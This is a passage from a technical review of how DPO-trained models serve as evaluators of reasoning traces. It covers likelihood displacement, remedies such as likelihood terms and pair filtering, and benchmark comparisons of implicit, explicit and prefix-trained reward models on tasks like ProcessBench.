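| Judging validity where a program can check steps | Perturbed, with harmless edits to winners | Cheap labels with a known error position |
| Predicting whether a particular solver will succeed | Sampled from shared prefixes, with rollouts | Utility depends on the solver |
| Choosing among finished traces by answer | Sampled whole traces | Answer labels need no rollouts |
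| The solver rarely fails on the available problems | Perturbed | Sampling finds few losers |
| Failures come from misreadings or bad plans | Sampled | Small edits rarely produce such errors |
| Rare but serious errors | Perturbed, by people or a trained injector | The editor controls how often they appear |
| Judging both steps and answers | Mixed, tuned on the solver's own errors | Each kind of pair supplies a distinction that the other lacks |

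## What happens when winner and loser are nearly identical

An edited trace often differs from the original by only a few tokens. DPO on such pairs can make the winner less probable even while the loss falls, because the loss depends only on the margin between winner and loser. It falls whenever the loser's log-probability drops further than the winner's.

Suppose the reference model gives the winner a log-probability of −20 and the loser −22, and training changes these to −23 and −35. At β = 0.1:

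| | Winner | Loser |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Log-probability before training | −20 | −22 |
| Log-probability after training | −23 | −35 |
| Log-ratio | −3 | −13 |
| Implicit reward | −0.3 | −1.3 |

The margin rises from 0 to 1 and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.31, but the winner is now about 20 times less likely (e³) and the loser about 440,000 times less likely (e¹³). Since probabilities add up to 1, other texts must have become more likely.

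This is bad for a solver, which now writes the correct trace less often. An evaluator only has to rank traces, and it still ranks this pair correctly. Whether it ranks other traces correctly depends on which outputs gained the probability that the correct trace lost.

### Why the winner falls

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, explain the effect with gradients. Let g_w be the gradient of the winner's log-probability, which is the direction of change in the model's weights that raises it fastest, and let g_l be the same for the loser. A small DPO step moves the weights along g_w − g_l, so to a first approximation

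change in log π(w) = C · (‖g_w‖² − g_w·g_l)

change in log π(l) = C · (g_w·g_l − ‖g_l‖²)

where C is the step size times β times σ(−margin). The gap between the two log-probabilities grows by C · ‖g_w − g_l‖², which is never negative. The winner itself falls, however, whenever the overlap g_w·g_l is larger than ‖g_w‖². If ‖g_w‖² = 4, ‖g_l‖² = 9 and the overlap is 5, the winner falls by C and the loser by 4C. Both can also rise, if the winner's gradient is the longer one. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues often found the loser's to be longer, in which case both fall.

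Nearly identical traces have a large overlap because they contain the same tokens in similar contexts. Take the edited version of Mia's trace, which has 12 + 10 = 24 but keeps the old ending, 30 − 22 = 8. At the edit, the loss raises the probability of 22 and lowers that of 24, which helps the winner. In the shared ending, the loss pushes the same tokens up in the winner and down in the loser, and the two pushes need not be equally strong. Suppose the model gives the 22 in the ending a probability of 0.95 after the correct total and 0.20 after the wrong one. The gradient on a token's raw output is 1 minus its probability, so the upward push has a strength of 0.05 and the downward push 0.80. To the extent that the network treats the two contexts alike, the token becomes less likely in both.

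Yuan, Zeng and colleagues prove this for a simplified model in which the two contexts share their raw outputs and the common tokens are at least as likely in the winner. In this model, the winner's probability falls more when the shared ending is longer. The winner also gains little at the edit if the model was already confident in its token there. A token with a probability of 99% can gain at most 0.01 in log-probability, while a margin of 1 at β = 0.1 requires a gap of 10 between the log-ratios, so most of that gap has to come from lowering the loser's probability.

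They checked the prediction by training GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of tweets. The winner's probability rose when one answer was "Positive" and the other "Negative". It fell when both answers continued with the same words after the label, and it fell further when that continuation was longer. The experiment tests the mechanism on a task that involves no reasoning.

Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues (2024) reported in *Smaug* that DPO lowers the winner's probability when pairs have a small edit distance, meaning that few insertions, deletions or replacements turn one text into the other. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues later adopted one of their assumptions and worked out how the probability changes at each position.

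Pairs whose winner and loser are nearly identical keep influencing training for longer. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) analyses a model whose log-probabilities are linear in a set of features, up to normalisation. If δ is the difference between the winner's and the loser's features, each update moves the model's parameters by a multiple of σ(−margin) · δ, where σ(−margin) is the pair's weight. The first step therefore raises the margin in proportion to ‖δ‖², so a pair with a tenth of the feature difference gains a hundredth as much margin. Its weight stays close to the initial value of one half after the weights of other pairs have fallen.

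### Where the lost probability goes

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named the fall in winners' probabilities "likelihood displacement". They call it benign if the texts that gain probability are about as good as the winner, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

Even with a single prompt and one-word answers, DPO can make the preferred answer less likely and shift probability to answers with the same meaning or the opposite meaning. Three models were trained with DPO on statements that they had to agree or disagree with. When Llama-3-8B learned to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03 at its lowest, but the answers that gained probability included "yes" and other spellings of the same answer. When OLMo-1B learned to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and the answers that gained included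 the opposite answer, "Yes".

A toy calculation shows how this can happen. A language model turns the text so far into a vector, the hidden embedding, and multiplies it by a vector for each token to get that token's raw output. Let the first coordinate of the token vectors stand for agreement and the second for emphasis, with "No" at (−1, 0), "Never" at (−1.2, 1) and "Yes" at (1, 0). Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden embedding along their difference, (0.2, −1). That changes the raw output of "No" by −0.2, "Never" by −1.24 and "Yes" by +0.2. The two negative answers differ mainly in emphasis, but "Never" is also slightly lower on agreement, so moving away from it raises "Yes". Training also adjusts the token vectors, which helps "No", so displacement depends on which effect is larger.

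For longer texts, Razin and colleagues derive the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES). Let H_w and H_l be the sums of the hidden embeddings over all positions in the winner and the loser. Then

CHES = H_w · H_l − ‖H_w‖²

and a higher score predicts a larger fall in the winner's probability. They trained models on subsets of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, a general instruction-following dataset. The order of the subsets by CHES matched the order by displacement exactly, while edit distance predicted almost nothing.

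This seems to contradict *Smaug*, but the two results may concern different ranges of similarity. Even the closest pairs in a general dataset probably differ by far more than one number. The formula also suggests why edit distance fails there. Two identical texts have a CHES of zero, but a loser much longer than the winner can score far above zero, because the inner products between hidden embeddings are nearly always positive. Razin and colleagues found that in high-scoring pairs, the loser was often longer than the winner.

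To explain why nothing in the DPO loss prevents displacement, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) prove in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* that the same loss follows from a second objective, which penalises departures from the reference model only on responses in the dataset. If some response outside the dataset has at least as high a reward as those inside, the best solution to this second objective reduces the probability of every response in the dataset by a factor of at least e. This condition nearly always holds, because a problem usually has only two traces in the dataset and a vast number outside it. The theorem doesn't show that training will find this solution, only that the loss doesn't distinguish it from the intended one.

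### When the evaluator still ranks correctly

The log-ratio ranks a training pair correctly whenever the margin is positive, however far both probabilities have fallen. If training lowers the log-probability of every candidate by the same amount, their order stays the same. In V-STaR, the verifier got better at choosing solutions while it got worse at writing them.

Plain likelihood is less dependable, because it also reflects each trace's probability under the reference model. Suppose the winner's log-likelihood starts at −35 and the loser's at −20, and training moves them to −36 and −31. The log-ratios are −1 and −11, so the margin is again 1 and the loss is again 0.31. But the loser is still about 150 (e⁵) times more likely than the winner, so an evaluator that ranked by plain likelihood would choose it. The loss does not penalise this wrong ranking, because it measures only change from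 the reference model.

The log-ratio can also misrank traces outside the training pairs. In the first example, the winner has an implicit reward of −0.3. Suppose another wrong trace for the same problem, perhaps the one that adds 3 + 5, never appeared in a pair and kept its old probability. Its implicit reward is 0, so it outranks the correct trace. A wrong trace that gained some of the lost probability scores even higher. Displacement also makes the log-ratio's natural zero unreliable as a cut-off, since it would reject the winner.

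An experiment by Razin and colleagues suggests that training on similar pairs can reverse the intended preference. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of its own responses. In over 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals. The model's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. If these rates reflect the model's probabilities, the log-ratio is log(0.334/0.744) = −0.80 for refusals as a group and log(0.666/0.256) = +0.96 for all other responses together. An evaluator built from this model would on the whole score compliance above refusal, even though the refusal was always preferred in pairs where only one response was a refusal. The closest parallel in reasoning is a dataset in which both traces in a pair are correct, or both are wrong.

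What a model learns from a preference pair spreads to similar texts. In a test of single updates, *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that responses close in meaning to the winner also gained probability, while unrelated ones barely moved. An evaluator needs this spread to generalise, but it may follow shared wording rather than shared reasoning. *TPO* gives an example with three solutions to an arithmetic problem on complex numbers. The first two take the operations in the right order but are laid out differently, and the third copies the layout of the first but adds before multiplying. The implicit reward ranked the third above the second, which *TPO* attributes to overlapping tokens. The example is imperfect because all three solutions make the same sign error when multiplying and reach wrong answers, although only the third also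 gets the order wrong. *TPO* gives only one other such case, but both concern ranking, which its main results do not.

### Adding a likelihood term

The most common remedy is to reward the winner's probability directly. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, sampled whole traces from a solver, paired correct with incorrect ones, and trained the solver with

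loss = DPO loss − α · log π_θ(w|x) / |w|

where |w| is the winner's length in tokens. They then repeated the procedure with the new solver. These are the accuracies of Llama-2-70B-chat after one round:

| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 55.6 | 77.8 | 12.5 |
| Imitating the winners | 65.2 | 79.8 | 16.8 |
| DPO | 61.8 | 82.8 | 12.4 |
| Imitation, then DPO | 60.3 | 83.5 | 10.5 |
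| DPO with the likelihood term | 73.1 | 84.8 | 17.7 |

On GSM8K, the winners' log-probabilities fell under plain DPO and rose with the extra term. Pang and colleagues sampled the traces separately, so a winner's probability can evidently fall even when the loser isn't a near-copy of it. Training only to imitate the winners raised the losers' probabilities almost as much as the winners', which may be why it helped less.

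These results are all for solvers. The margin kept growing on GSM8K with and without the term, so the 11-point difference in accuracy is weak evidence of which model would rank traces better.

The term starts out weaker than the DPO gradient, but it stays constant while the DPO gradient shrinks as the margin grows. With α = 1, β = 0.1 and a winner of 100 tokens, the term pushes the winner's log-probability up with a strength of 0.01. DPO pushes with a strength of β · σ(−margin), which falls from 0.05 at the start to 0.005 at a margin of 3. In the gradient example with values 4, 5 and 9, the winner's log-probability rises once the total push on the winner is more than 1.25 times the push on the loser. The ratio of the two pushes is 1.2 at the start, 1.4 at a margin of 1 and 3.1 at a margin of 3, so the winner's log-probability would dip a little before it recovered.

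The drawback for an evaluator is that its score no longer depends on comparisons alone. The term raises the score of everything in the winner, including its layout and any steps it shares with the loser, so correct traces in another style may score lower by comparison. Pang and colleagues also say it is unclear whether the term is necessary when the traces come from other models.

### Penalising only a fall

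DPO-Positive, the method from *Smaug*, leaves the winner alone unless it drops below its original probability. In the form that Yuan, Zeng and colleagues give, it replaces the margin in the DPO loss with

margin − λ · max(0, log π_ref(w|x) − log π_θ(w|x))

In the opening example, the winner's log-probability has fallen by 3. With λ = 0.5, the value inside the sigmoid is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so the same change now raises the loss from 0.69 before training to 0.97. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues tested this method on summaries of Reddit posts. Winners consistently became more likely with it and with other methods that explicitly support the winner, whereas the probabilities of both winner and loser tended to fall under plain DPO.

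The penalty works better for an evaluator than a constant likelihood term because it falls to zero once the winner's probability is back at its starting value, so it interferes less with the score. λ still has to be chosen well, since a large enough fall in the loser's probability can outweigh the penalty. The penalty also applies only to the winners in the data, so another correct solution to the same problem can lose probability without being penalised.

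Pipano and colleagues change the divergence instead. Their loss, SquaredPO, gives a trace with probability ratio t = π_θ/π_ref the implicit reward β · log(t)/t rather than β · log(t). This reward becomes steeply negative as t falls, which discourages displacement, and they report that the trained model writes summaries about as well as a DPO model. Using the reward to evaluate traces would require care, because log(t)/t peaks at t = e and then declines. A trace that training made 10 times more likely therefore scores lower than one it made 3 times more likely. Ranking by t avoids this reversal, but t isn't the score that the loss trained.

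### Restricting or reweighting the loss

If the shared ending causes the damage, a program can align the two traces in an edited pair and apply the loss only to the tokens that differ. *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pairwise Data for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) instead gives the differing tokens extra weight. Masking the shared tokens removes the conflicting gradients on "30 − 22 = 8", but, like cutting the trace off at the edit, it gives the model no direct training on text that follows a mistake.

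The tokens that differ are also not all equally wrong. If the edit turns 12 + 10 = 22 into 12 + 30 = 42, the mistake is the 30, and 42 is the correct sum of the new numbers. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that penalising the later tokens of a wrong passage as strongly as the first may be suboptimal, because the later tokens often follow sensibly from what comes before them.

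*TPO* goes in another direction and gives more weight to steps that resemble each other. It pairs the k-th step of one trace with the k-th step of the other and multiplies their difference in implicit reward by

1 + cos(e_w, e_l)

where e_w and e_l are vectors that represent the meaning of the two steps. The cosine is near 1 for steps with nearly the same meaning and near 0 for unrelated ones, so a subtle difference counts for up to twice as much. The shared steps before a branch still contribute nothing, because their difference is zero.

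After an edit, however, this weighting could make displacement worse. The steps "30 − 22 = 8" are identical in both traces but follow different totals, so their difference isn't zero and their weight is the maximum, 2. *TPO* builds its data from sampled branches, where such identical steps should be less common. The measured benefit of the weights is small. Removing them lowered average accuracy on four maths sets from 54.4% to 54.0% for one solver and from 73.4% to 73.1% for another, although 20 repeated runs showed that the difference was not chance. An evaluator that scores one trace at a time can't use the weights, because they depend on a second trace.

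### Filtering the pairs

Razin and colleagues prefer to filter the data. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES prevented the drop in refusals and raised the refusal rate more than adding a likelihood term to the loss did. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites this as evidence that filtering can work better than the extra term.

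This filter may be too strict for training a reasoning evaluator, because it would probably discard most edited pairs, and with them the comparisons that isolate a single mistake. *DCRM* (2025) argues for nearly the opposite selection, favouring pairs that differ little overall but in many of the respects that matter. Both aims can be met by keeping the close pairs and adding a penalty that protects the winner. When *TPO* trained a solver with DPO, losers of moderate quality worked better than those that were nearly as good as the winner or much worse.

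### Length as a false margin

The implicit reward is a sum over tokens, so a difference in length can create a margin unrelated to the reasoning. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) found that DPO lowers token probabilities in general. Suppose it lowers every token's log-probability by 0.02. A winner of 100 tokens then has a log-ratio of −2, and a loser of 400 tokens has −8. At β = 0.1 the margin is 0.6, which gives the winner a 65% chance of being preferred, regardless of the reasoning in either trace. A wrong trace of 100 tokens would have the same margin over a correct one of 400.

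The bias can also favour length. The same study found that models with a smaller β wrote longer outputs, and interpreted this as a sign that they had learned to prefer them.

Dividing each trace's log-ratio by its length removes the false margin in this example, since both averages are −0.02. But the shared steps no longer cancel, and mistakes in long traces become harder to detect. If a faulty step lowers the log-ratio by 6, the average drops by 0.06 in a trace of 100 tokens but by only 0.015 in one of 400. Averaging doesn't prevent displacement either. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues show that the winner is more likely to rise under a length-averaged loss when the two lengths are very different, but in their experiments the two averages still fell together.

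Another variant, R-DPO, subtracts α · (|w| − |l|) from the margin inside the loss. With α = 0.002, this adds 0.6 to the margin for the pair above, because its loser is longer, so training puts less pressure on the model to widen the margin by lowering the probability of long texts. The right α depends on the dataset, and an evaluator may need a different one for each solver.

Before training, it helps to count how often the shorter trace wins. If it wins 70% of the time, an evaluator that always picks the shorter trace will agree with 70% of the labels. Held-out pairs from the same source won't reveal this shortcut, but pairs of equal length will. Edited pairs have an advantage here because an edit such as changing 22 to 24 doesn't affect length.

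## How well the trained evaluators judge whole and partial traces

An evaluator can rank finished traces well and still misidentify the faulty step, so whole and partial traces need separate tests. A conventional reward model is a natural baseline for a DPO-trained evaluator because it can start from the same language model and learn from the same pairs. Its small output layer converts the network's hidden embedding at the end of the trace into a single number. Researchers call this an explicit score, and they call the DPO-trained model's log-ratio an implicit score.

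### Whole traces

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained explicit and implicit reward models from Gemma and Mistral models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The preference data covered chat replies, answers to instructions and summaries. On held-out data from the training source, the explicit model was more accurate in 52% of experiments. On data from other sources, it was more accurate over 90% of the time, though the implicit model's accuracy was only 3% lower on average and 7% lower at worst.

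Lin and colleagues also tested two kinds of change separately. One test changed the prompts from Reddit posts to news articles, and the other kept the same prompts but used answers written by Llama-3-8B. The implicit model did worse in both. The second kind of change occurs whenever a reasoning evaluator judges a new solver, but Lin and colleagues left reasoning tasks to future work.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) show in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that a DPO-trained evaluator can learn to recognise correct answers without learning to write them reliably. This contradicts the proposed explanation that such an evaluator has a harder job because it must learn to do both. They prove that it can score every correct answer at least δ above every wrong one while the total probability of correct answers grows by a factor of at most e^(δ/β), which is about 22,000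 when δ = 1 and β = 0.1. If the reference model writes a correct answer once in a billion attempts, the evaluator could separate right from wrong perfectly and still write a correct answer only once in about 45,000 attempts.

Their experiment used Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start, which are easy to check but hard to find. A 1-billion-parameter model trained with DPO distinguished valid from invalid routes in 99.3% of test pairs, compared with 98.0% for the explicit model, but never wrote a valid route itself. V-STaR's verifier similarly improved at choosing solutions while getting worse at writing them.

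Razin and colleagues put the weakness down to wording. They work out how training on one pair changes the score of some other trace, on the simplifying assumption that the hidden embeddings stay fixed. For the explicit model, the change is proportional to

h_new · (h_w − h_l)

where the three vectors are the embeddings of the new trace, the winner and the loser. Only the embeddings matter, and these tend to be similar for texts with similar meanings. For the implicit model, the change is a sum over pairs of positions, one in the new trace and one in a training trace. Each pair contributes the product of its embeddings multiplied by a coefficient ρ. If a is the token in the new trace and b the token in the winner, then

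ρ = 1[a = b] − Q(a) − P(b) + Σ_v P(v) Q(v)

Here 1[a = b] is 1 if the tokens match and 0 otherwise, P is the model's next-token distribution at the new trace's position, and Q is its next-token distribution at the winner's position. The loser's terms have the same form and the opposite sign.

Suppose the winner for Mia's problem ends "the change is 8", and the model gives "8" and "eight" a probability of one half each. For another trace that ends in "8", ρ is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.5. For one that ends in "eight", it is −0.5. Raising the winner's score therefore lowers the score of an equally correct trace that ends in "eight", because making one word more likely makes the other less likely. The effect is stronger the better both words fit the context.

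In a controlled test, Razin and colleagues trained evaluators to prefer statements of agreement to statements of disagreement, then replaced both with paraphrases. The explicit models ranked every paraphrased pair correctly. The implicit ones got about 2% right, much worse than guessing, so training had reversed their ranking of the new wordings. That test used only four short answers of each kind. With ordinary preference data and six models of up to 8 billion parameters, the explicit models were again more robust when GPT-4.1 paraphrased or translated the answers. But the implicit models did as well or better when the subject changed, for example from chat to maths and code. This is hard to reconcile with the 90% figure of Lin and colleagues, whose test data changed in several ways at once. If wording is the explanation, a reasoning evaluator should lose the most accuracy when another solver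 makes a familiar argument in unfamiliar words.

Alex Nikulkov's *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* has the widest range of model sizes. These are the shares of held-out chat pairs that each evaluator ranked correctly, first from whole responses and then from the first half of each:

| Base model | DPO, whole | Conventional, whole | DPO, half | Conventional, half |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
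| Qwen3-0.6B | 78.2 | 83.9 | 73.6 | 48.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 83.0 | 90.3 | 77.8 | 52.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.6 | 93.5 | 78.3 | 60.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.4 | 92.6 | 79.8 | 51.1 |

On whole responses, the DPO-trained models scored between 78.2% and 84.4% across all seven base models, and the conventional ones between 83.9% and 93.5%. The gap widened from 5.7 points for the smallest Qwen model to 10.9 for the largest. The trend was similar on the maths questions of RewardBench 2, a separate test, where the DPO-trained evaluator led at 0.6 billion parameters (38.3 against 25.1) but trailed at 32 billion (48.1 against 68.9). Some of the difference may come from the training set-up, since Nikulkov trained the DPO models with different software and a learning rate 20 times lower than for the conventional ones.

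The gap nearly disappears when evaluators choose among maths traces from the solver that produced their training data. Gao and colleagues trained several evaluators on one correct and one wrong trace per problem, then had them pick from 4, 16 or 64 new traces by the same solver. With Qwen3-8B, average accuracy on two problem sets was 46.7% for the DPO-trained evaluator and 47.3% for Q-RM, an explicit evaluator. With Qwen3-0.6B, the DPO-trained evaluator's accuracy on MATH-500 rose only from 41.6% with 4 candidates to 42.2% with 64. The comparison omits random choice and majority voting, so it ranks the evaluators but doesn't show how much of the possible gain each one captured.

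### One total, many divisions

DPO models score higher in the half-response columns. The conventional models are close to chance there because their loss uses only the score at the last token and does not constrain earlier outputs. DPO's log-ratio is a running total over tokens, so much of it has accumulated by the halfway point. However, half a response is easier to judge in chat than in maths, because tone and layout can reveal the better reply early, while the first half of a wrong maths trace may contain no errors.

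Two methods use these running totals as process rewards. Implicit PRM, the method of Yuan and colleagues, can learn from single traces instead of pairs. If r is a trace's implicit reward, and z is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

loss = −z log σ(r) − (1 − z) log(1 − σ(r))

PRIME (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) applies this to reinforcement learning. As the solver changes, it keeps retraining the evaluator on the solver's latest traces, using automatically checked answers as labels. This is practical because nobody has to label steps or run rollouts for each update.

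Gao and colleagues object that both this loss and the DPO loss constrain only the total. Here are two ways to divide a total of −2 among the steps of the trace that answers 18:

| Step | First division | Second division |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 × 3 = 12 | +0.3 | −1.5 |
| 2 × 5 = 10 | +0.2 | −0.3 |
| 30 − 12 = 18 | −2.1 | +0.1 |
| Answer: 18 | −0.4 | −0.3 |
| Total | −2.0 | −2.0 |

The Implicit PRM loss on this trace is 0.13 in both cases. The DPO loss is also the same in both, whatever the winner's score. But in the first division the low score falls on the step that leaves out the notebooks, while in the second it falls on a correct multiplication. An evaluator with the second division would choose just as well among finished traces, but in a search it would discard good prefixes after one step.

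Enough correct traces that begin with 4 × 3 = 12 would rule out the second division, because their totals would have to make up for the −1.5. But training sets contain only a few traces per problem.

### Training every prefix on the outcome

The remedy of Gao and colleagues is the implicit prefix-value reward model (IPVRM). It keeps the log-ratio but averages it over the t tokens written so far:

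v(t) = (β/t) Σ_{i ≤ t} log(π_θ / π_ref)

The loss then applies to every prefix of a trace with T tokens, not just to the complete trace:

loss = −(1/T) Σ_t [ z log σ(v(t) − m) + (1 − z) log(1 − σ(v(t) + m)) ]

The label z is still the outcome of the whole trace, and m is a margin that pushes the scores of successful and unsuccessful traces further apart. In the second division above, the first step would incur a large penalty, because other traces that open with 4 × 3 = 12 mostly succeed, and each of them now adds a penalty for a low score at that point.

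With m = 0 and unfiltered samples, the best value of σ(v) is the success rate from the prefix, so a prefix that succeeds 75% of the time should get 0.75. With m = 1, the best value for that prefix is 0.86. Keeping one correct and one wrong trace per problem distorts the frequencies further, and Gao and colleagues don't claim the scores are calibrated. The log-ratio also has a ceiling, because no token can have a probability above 1. If the reference model's log-probability averages −0.3 per token, the average log-ratio cannot exceed 0.3, so at β = 1 σ(v) cannot exceed 0.57.

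Temporally coherent reward modelling, Nikulkov's method, starts from a conventional reward model. If r_k is the score after token k and r_K the score at the end, the loss is

Bradley–Terry loss + a Σ_k (r_k − r_K)² + b Σ_k (r_k − r_{k+1})²

with both sums taken over the winner and the loser, a = 0.01 and b = 0.1. The first penalty pulls every intermediate score towards the final one, and the second pulls it towards the next one. Since the number that minimises squared error is the average, the ideal score of a prefix is the average final score of its continuations. If correct traces end at 2 and wrong ones at −1, a prefix that succeeds 75% of the time should score 1.25. This is the ordinary average, without the exponential weighting that makes DPO's soft values so generous to unlikely successes.

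Training treats the second number in each bracket as a fixed target, so that the final score doesn't drift towards the early ones. Nikulkov says that this protects accuracy on whole responses, but in the published figures for the first penalty, at a weight of 0.1, accuracy was lower with fixed targets (88.3%) than without them (90.8%). On chat, with Qwen3-32B, the whole method raised accuracy on half responses from 60.1% to 88.9%, and accuracy on whole responses stayed at about 93.5%. The DPO-trained evaluator was still more accurate on half responses with Qwen models of 0.6, 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. The intermediate scores are also not quite extreme enough, since a high one tends to be followed by an even higher final score.

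Another option is to label the steps with less computation. Lee, Hong and Lee (2026) do this in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* by calculating each label from a language model's probabilities. A step scores well if it raises the log-probability of the right answer and lowers that of several wrong ones. If a step in Mia's problem raises the log-probability of 8 by 0.5 and lowers that of 18 by 0.3, its label is 0.8 before rescaling. Compared with eight rollouts per step, this method cut generated text by 98% and labelling time by 84%. An evaluator trained on these labels scored 58.8 on PRMBench, a test of step-level judgement, compared with 38.8 with rollout labels. The evaluator has a conventional output layer and uses no preference pairs, so the method is an alternative to DPO and doesn't show how to improve it.

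### Finding the first error

ProcessBench tests whether the division among steps is right. These are average F1 scores over its four problem sets. The first four rows come from Gao and colleagues and the last from Nikulkov:

| Base model | DPO | Implicit PRM | Trained on every prefix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 27.8 | 25.4 | 39.1 (IPVRM) |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 27.5 | 27.9 | 34.0 (IPVRM) |
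| Llama-3.2-3B | 31.9 | 30.0 | 38.3 (IPVRM) |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4 | 42.2 | 45.6 (IPVRM) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.2 | 42.8 | 44.9 (temporally coherent) |

Prefix training helps in every row, but the gain over DPO falls from 11.3 points with the smallest Qwen model to 3.2 with the 8-billion-parameter one. Either larger models find a sensible division without help, or something else limits scores to around 45 for all the methods. DPO and Implicit PRM score similarly, which suggests that pairing the outcome labels hardly matters for this test.

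Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, trained on step labels, scores 78.3. The gap from 45 can't be attributed to DPO alone, because the Qwen model is also at least nine times larger, starts from a model specialised in maths and was trained on much richer labels. Size is probably the least important of these differences, since the 7-billion-parameter version scores 73.5. Step labels don't guarantee a high score, since two Llama-3.1-8B evaluators in Nikulkov's comparison were trained on them and scored 28.4 and 26.6.

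The results also depend on the scoring rule. Gao and colleagues trained IPVRM on averages over whole prefixes, but they computed their main ProcessBench scores by summing the log-ratios within the current step only. They chose this rule because it gave higher F1 for all the implicit evaluators. The quantity used in the test is therefore not quite the same as the one the loss trained, although the method was meant to make them match.

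Nikulkov chose a rule and a cut-off for each model by its F1 on GSM8K, which also makes up a quarter of the average. The DPO-trained evaluator scored 72.1 on GSM8K, which has easy problems, and 26.7 on Omni-MATH, which has hard ones. Removing the reference-model term, which the theory requires, lowered the GSM8K score to 57.7 and raised the Omni-MATH score to 36.7. The temporally coherent model's lead of 1.7 points comes mostly from OlympiadBench, where it scored 34.8 against 28.0, and it was behind on GSM8K.

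Training also involves a trade-off between choosing traces and finding errors. When Gao and colleagues gave later prefixes more weight in the IPVRM loss, Qwen3-0.6B's average best-of-N accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 45.2% to 46.5%, but its ProcessBench F1 fell from 39.1 to 37.2. Giving early prefixes more weight lowered accuracy to 43.1% and raised F1 to 40.1. Late prefixes contain the answer, which is most of the information required to choose between traces, whereas finding the first error requires good scores before the answer appears.

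Scores for individual tokens carry very little information. Gao and colleagues cut traces at random points, tried the five most likely next tokens at each and completed every branch once. The accumulated prefix score predicted success moderately well, with an area under the curve of 0.64, where 0.5 is chance. The change in score from the new token had a correlation of 0.02 with success. A high correlation was unlikely, because one completion is a noisy measure of a branch's chance of success and one token seldom decides the outcome. Even so, a coloured map of token scores is not good evidence that an evaluator has located a mistake.

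### Whether other pairs would settle the division

Shared-prefix and perturbed pairs address the same problem by changing the training data. The shared steps cancel in the DPO loss, so training can't reduce the loss by scoring them lower. If a pair stops one step after the shared steps, the whole margin comes from that step.

Direct preference optimisation fixes the difference between the scores of two steps at one point, but not the level of either score. Suppose the reference model continues with 12 + 10 = 22 in 38% of samples, with 30 − 12 = 18 in 12%, and with other wordings in the rest. At β = 1, scores of +0.14 and −0.71 give a margin of 0.85. Scores of −0.36 and −1.21 give the same margin, but both steps are then less likely than under the reference model, and the lost probability goes to the other wordings. This fall in the probability of the correct step is called likelihood displacement.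 A search would still choose the correct addition over the subtraction, but a ProcessBench rule with a cut-off at zero would mark it as an error.

So step pairs should help most with choosing the next step, and less with locating errors unless training also keeps the preferred step's probability from falling. The limited evidence is consistent with this. In experiments by Zhai and colleagues and by Lai and colleagues, training on step pairs gave better rankings than training on whole traces. Chi and Wang's evaluator, trained on perturbed logic derivations, did poorly on ProcessBench, but its training included no maths and used a different loss. None of these studies tested a DPO-trained evaluator on ProcessBench. A useful experiment would train three copies of one base model with DPO, one each on whole-trace, shared-prefix and perturbed pairs, using the same problems and the same number of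 training tokens, and compare all three with IPVRM.

### Other solvers, longer traces, larger models

Gao and colleagues trained their evaluators on traces in a rigid format, with each step tagged by an action such as ASSESS, ADVANCE or VERIFY. ProcessBench traces have no such tags. The DPO-trained evaluator was competitive at selecting traces but weak at detecting errors in ProcessBench, which could be due to the unfamiliar format, the need to judge steps, or both. Gao and colleagues present the result as evidence of the mismatch between whole-trace training and prefix scoring, but both the format and the task differed between their two tests. Testing the evaluator on some of the solver's own tagged traces, with the steps labelled for errors, would separate the effects of format and task.

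The subject of the training data can matter more than the method. The temporally coherent model scored 44.9 on ProcessBench after training on maths traces and 23.7 after training on general preference data. Both versions started from the same Llama model.

Even with a perfect division, the scores would depend on the solver that wrote the training traces. An evaluator trained on a weak solver's traces will therefore probably score a strong solver's traces too low, particularly on hard problems.

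Long traces that backtrack are harder to judge, and these experiments provide little evidence about them because Nikulkov capped responses at 1,024 tokens and the traces in ProcessBench are short too. A reasoning model may write 30 − 12 = 18, account for the notebooks two lines later and finish correctly. A good value function should dip at the subtraction and recover at the correction. A rule that reports the first low score would still flag the dip, so it is the wrong rule for such traces even if every score is right.

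The length bias of summed log-ratios also grows as the trace gets longer. Over 20,000 tokens, a spurious drift of only −0.001 per token lowers the score by 1 at β = 0.05, which equals the full reward for a correct answer in the usual scheme. IPVRM avoids this by averaging, but after 10,000 tokens a 50-token step is only 0.5% of the tokens averaged.

Gao and colleagues and Razin and colleagues used models of up to 8 billion parameters. Only Nikulkov tested larger ones, using chat data. As models grow, DPO catches up with prefix training on ProcessBench but falls further behind the conventional model on whole chat responses. We can only guess whether either trend continues in the much larger models that now write the hardest traces.

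### From choosing traces to rewarding them

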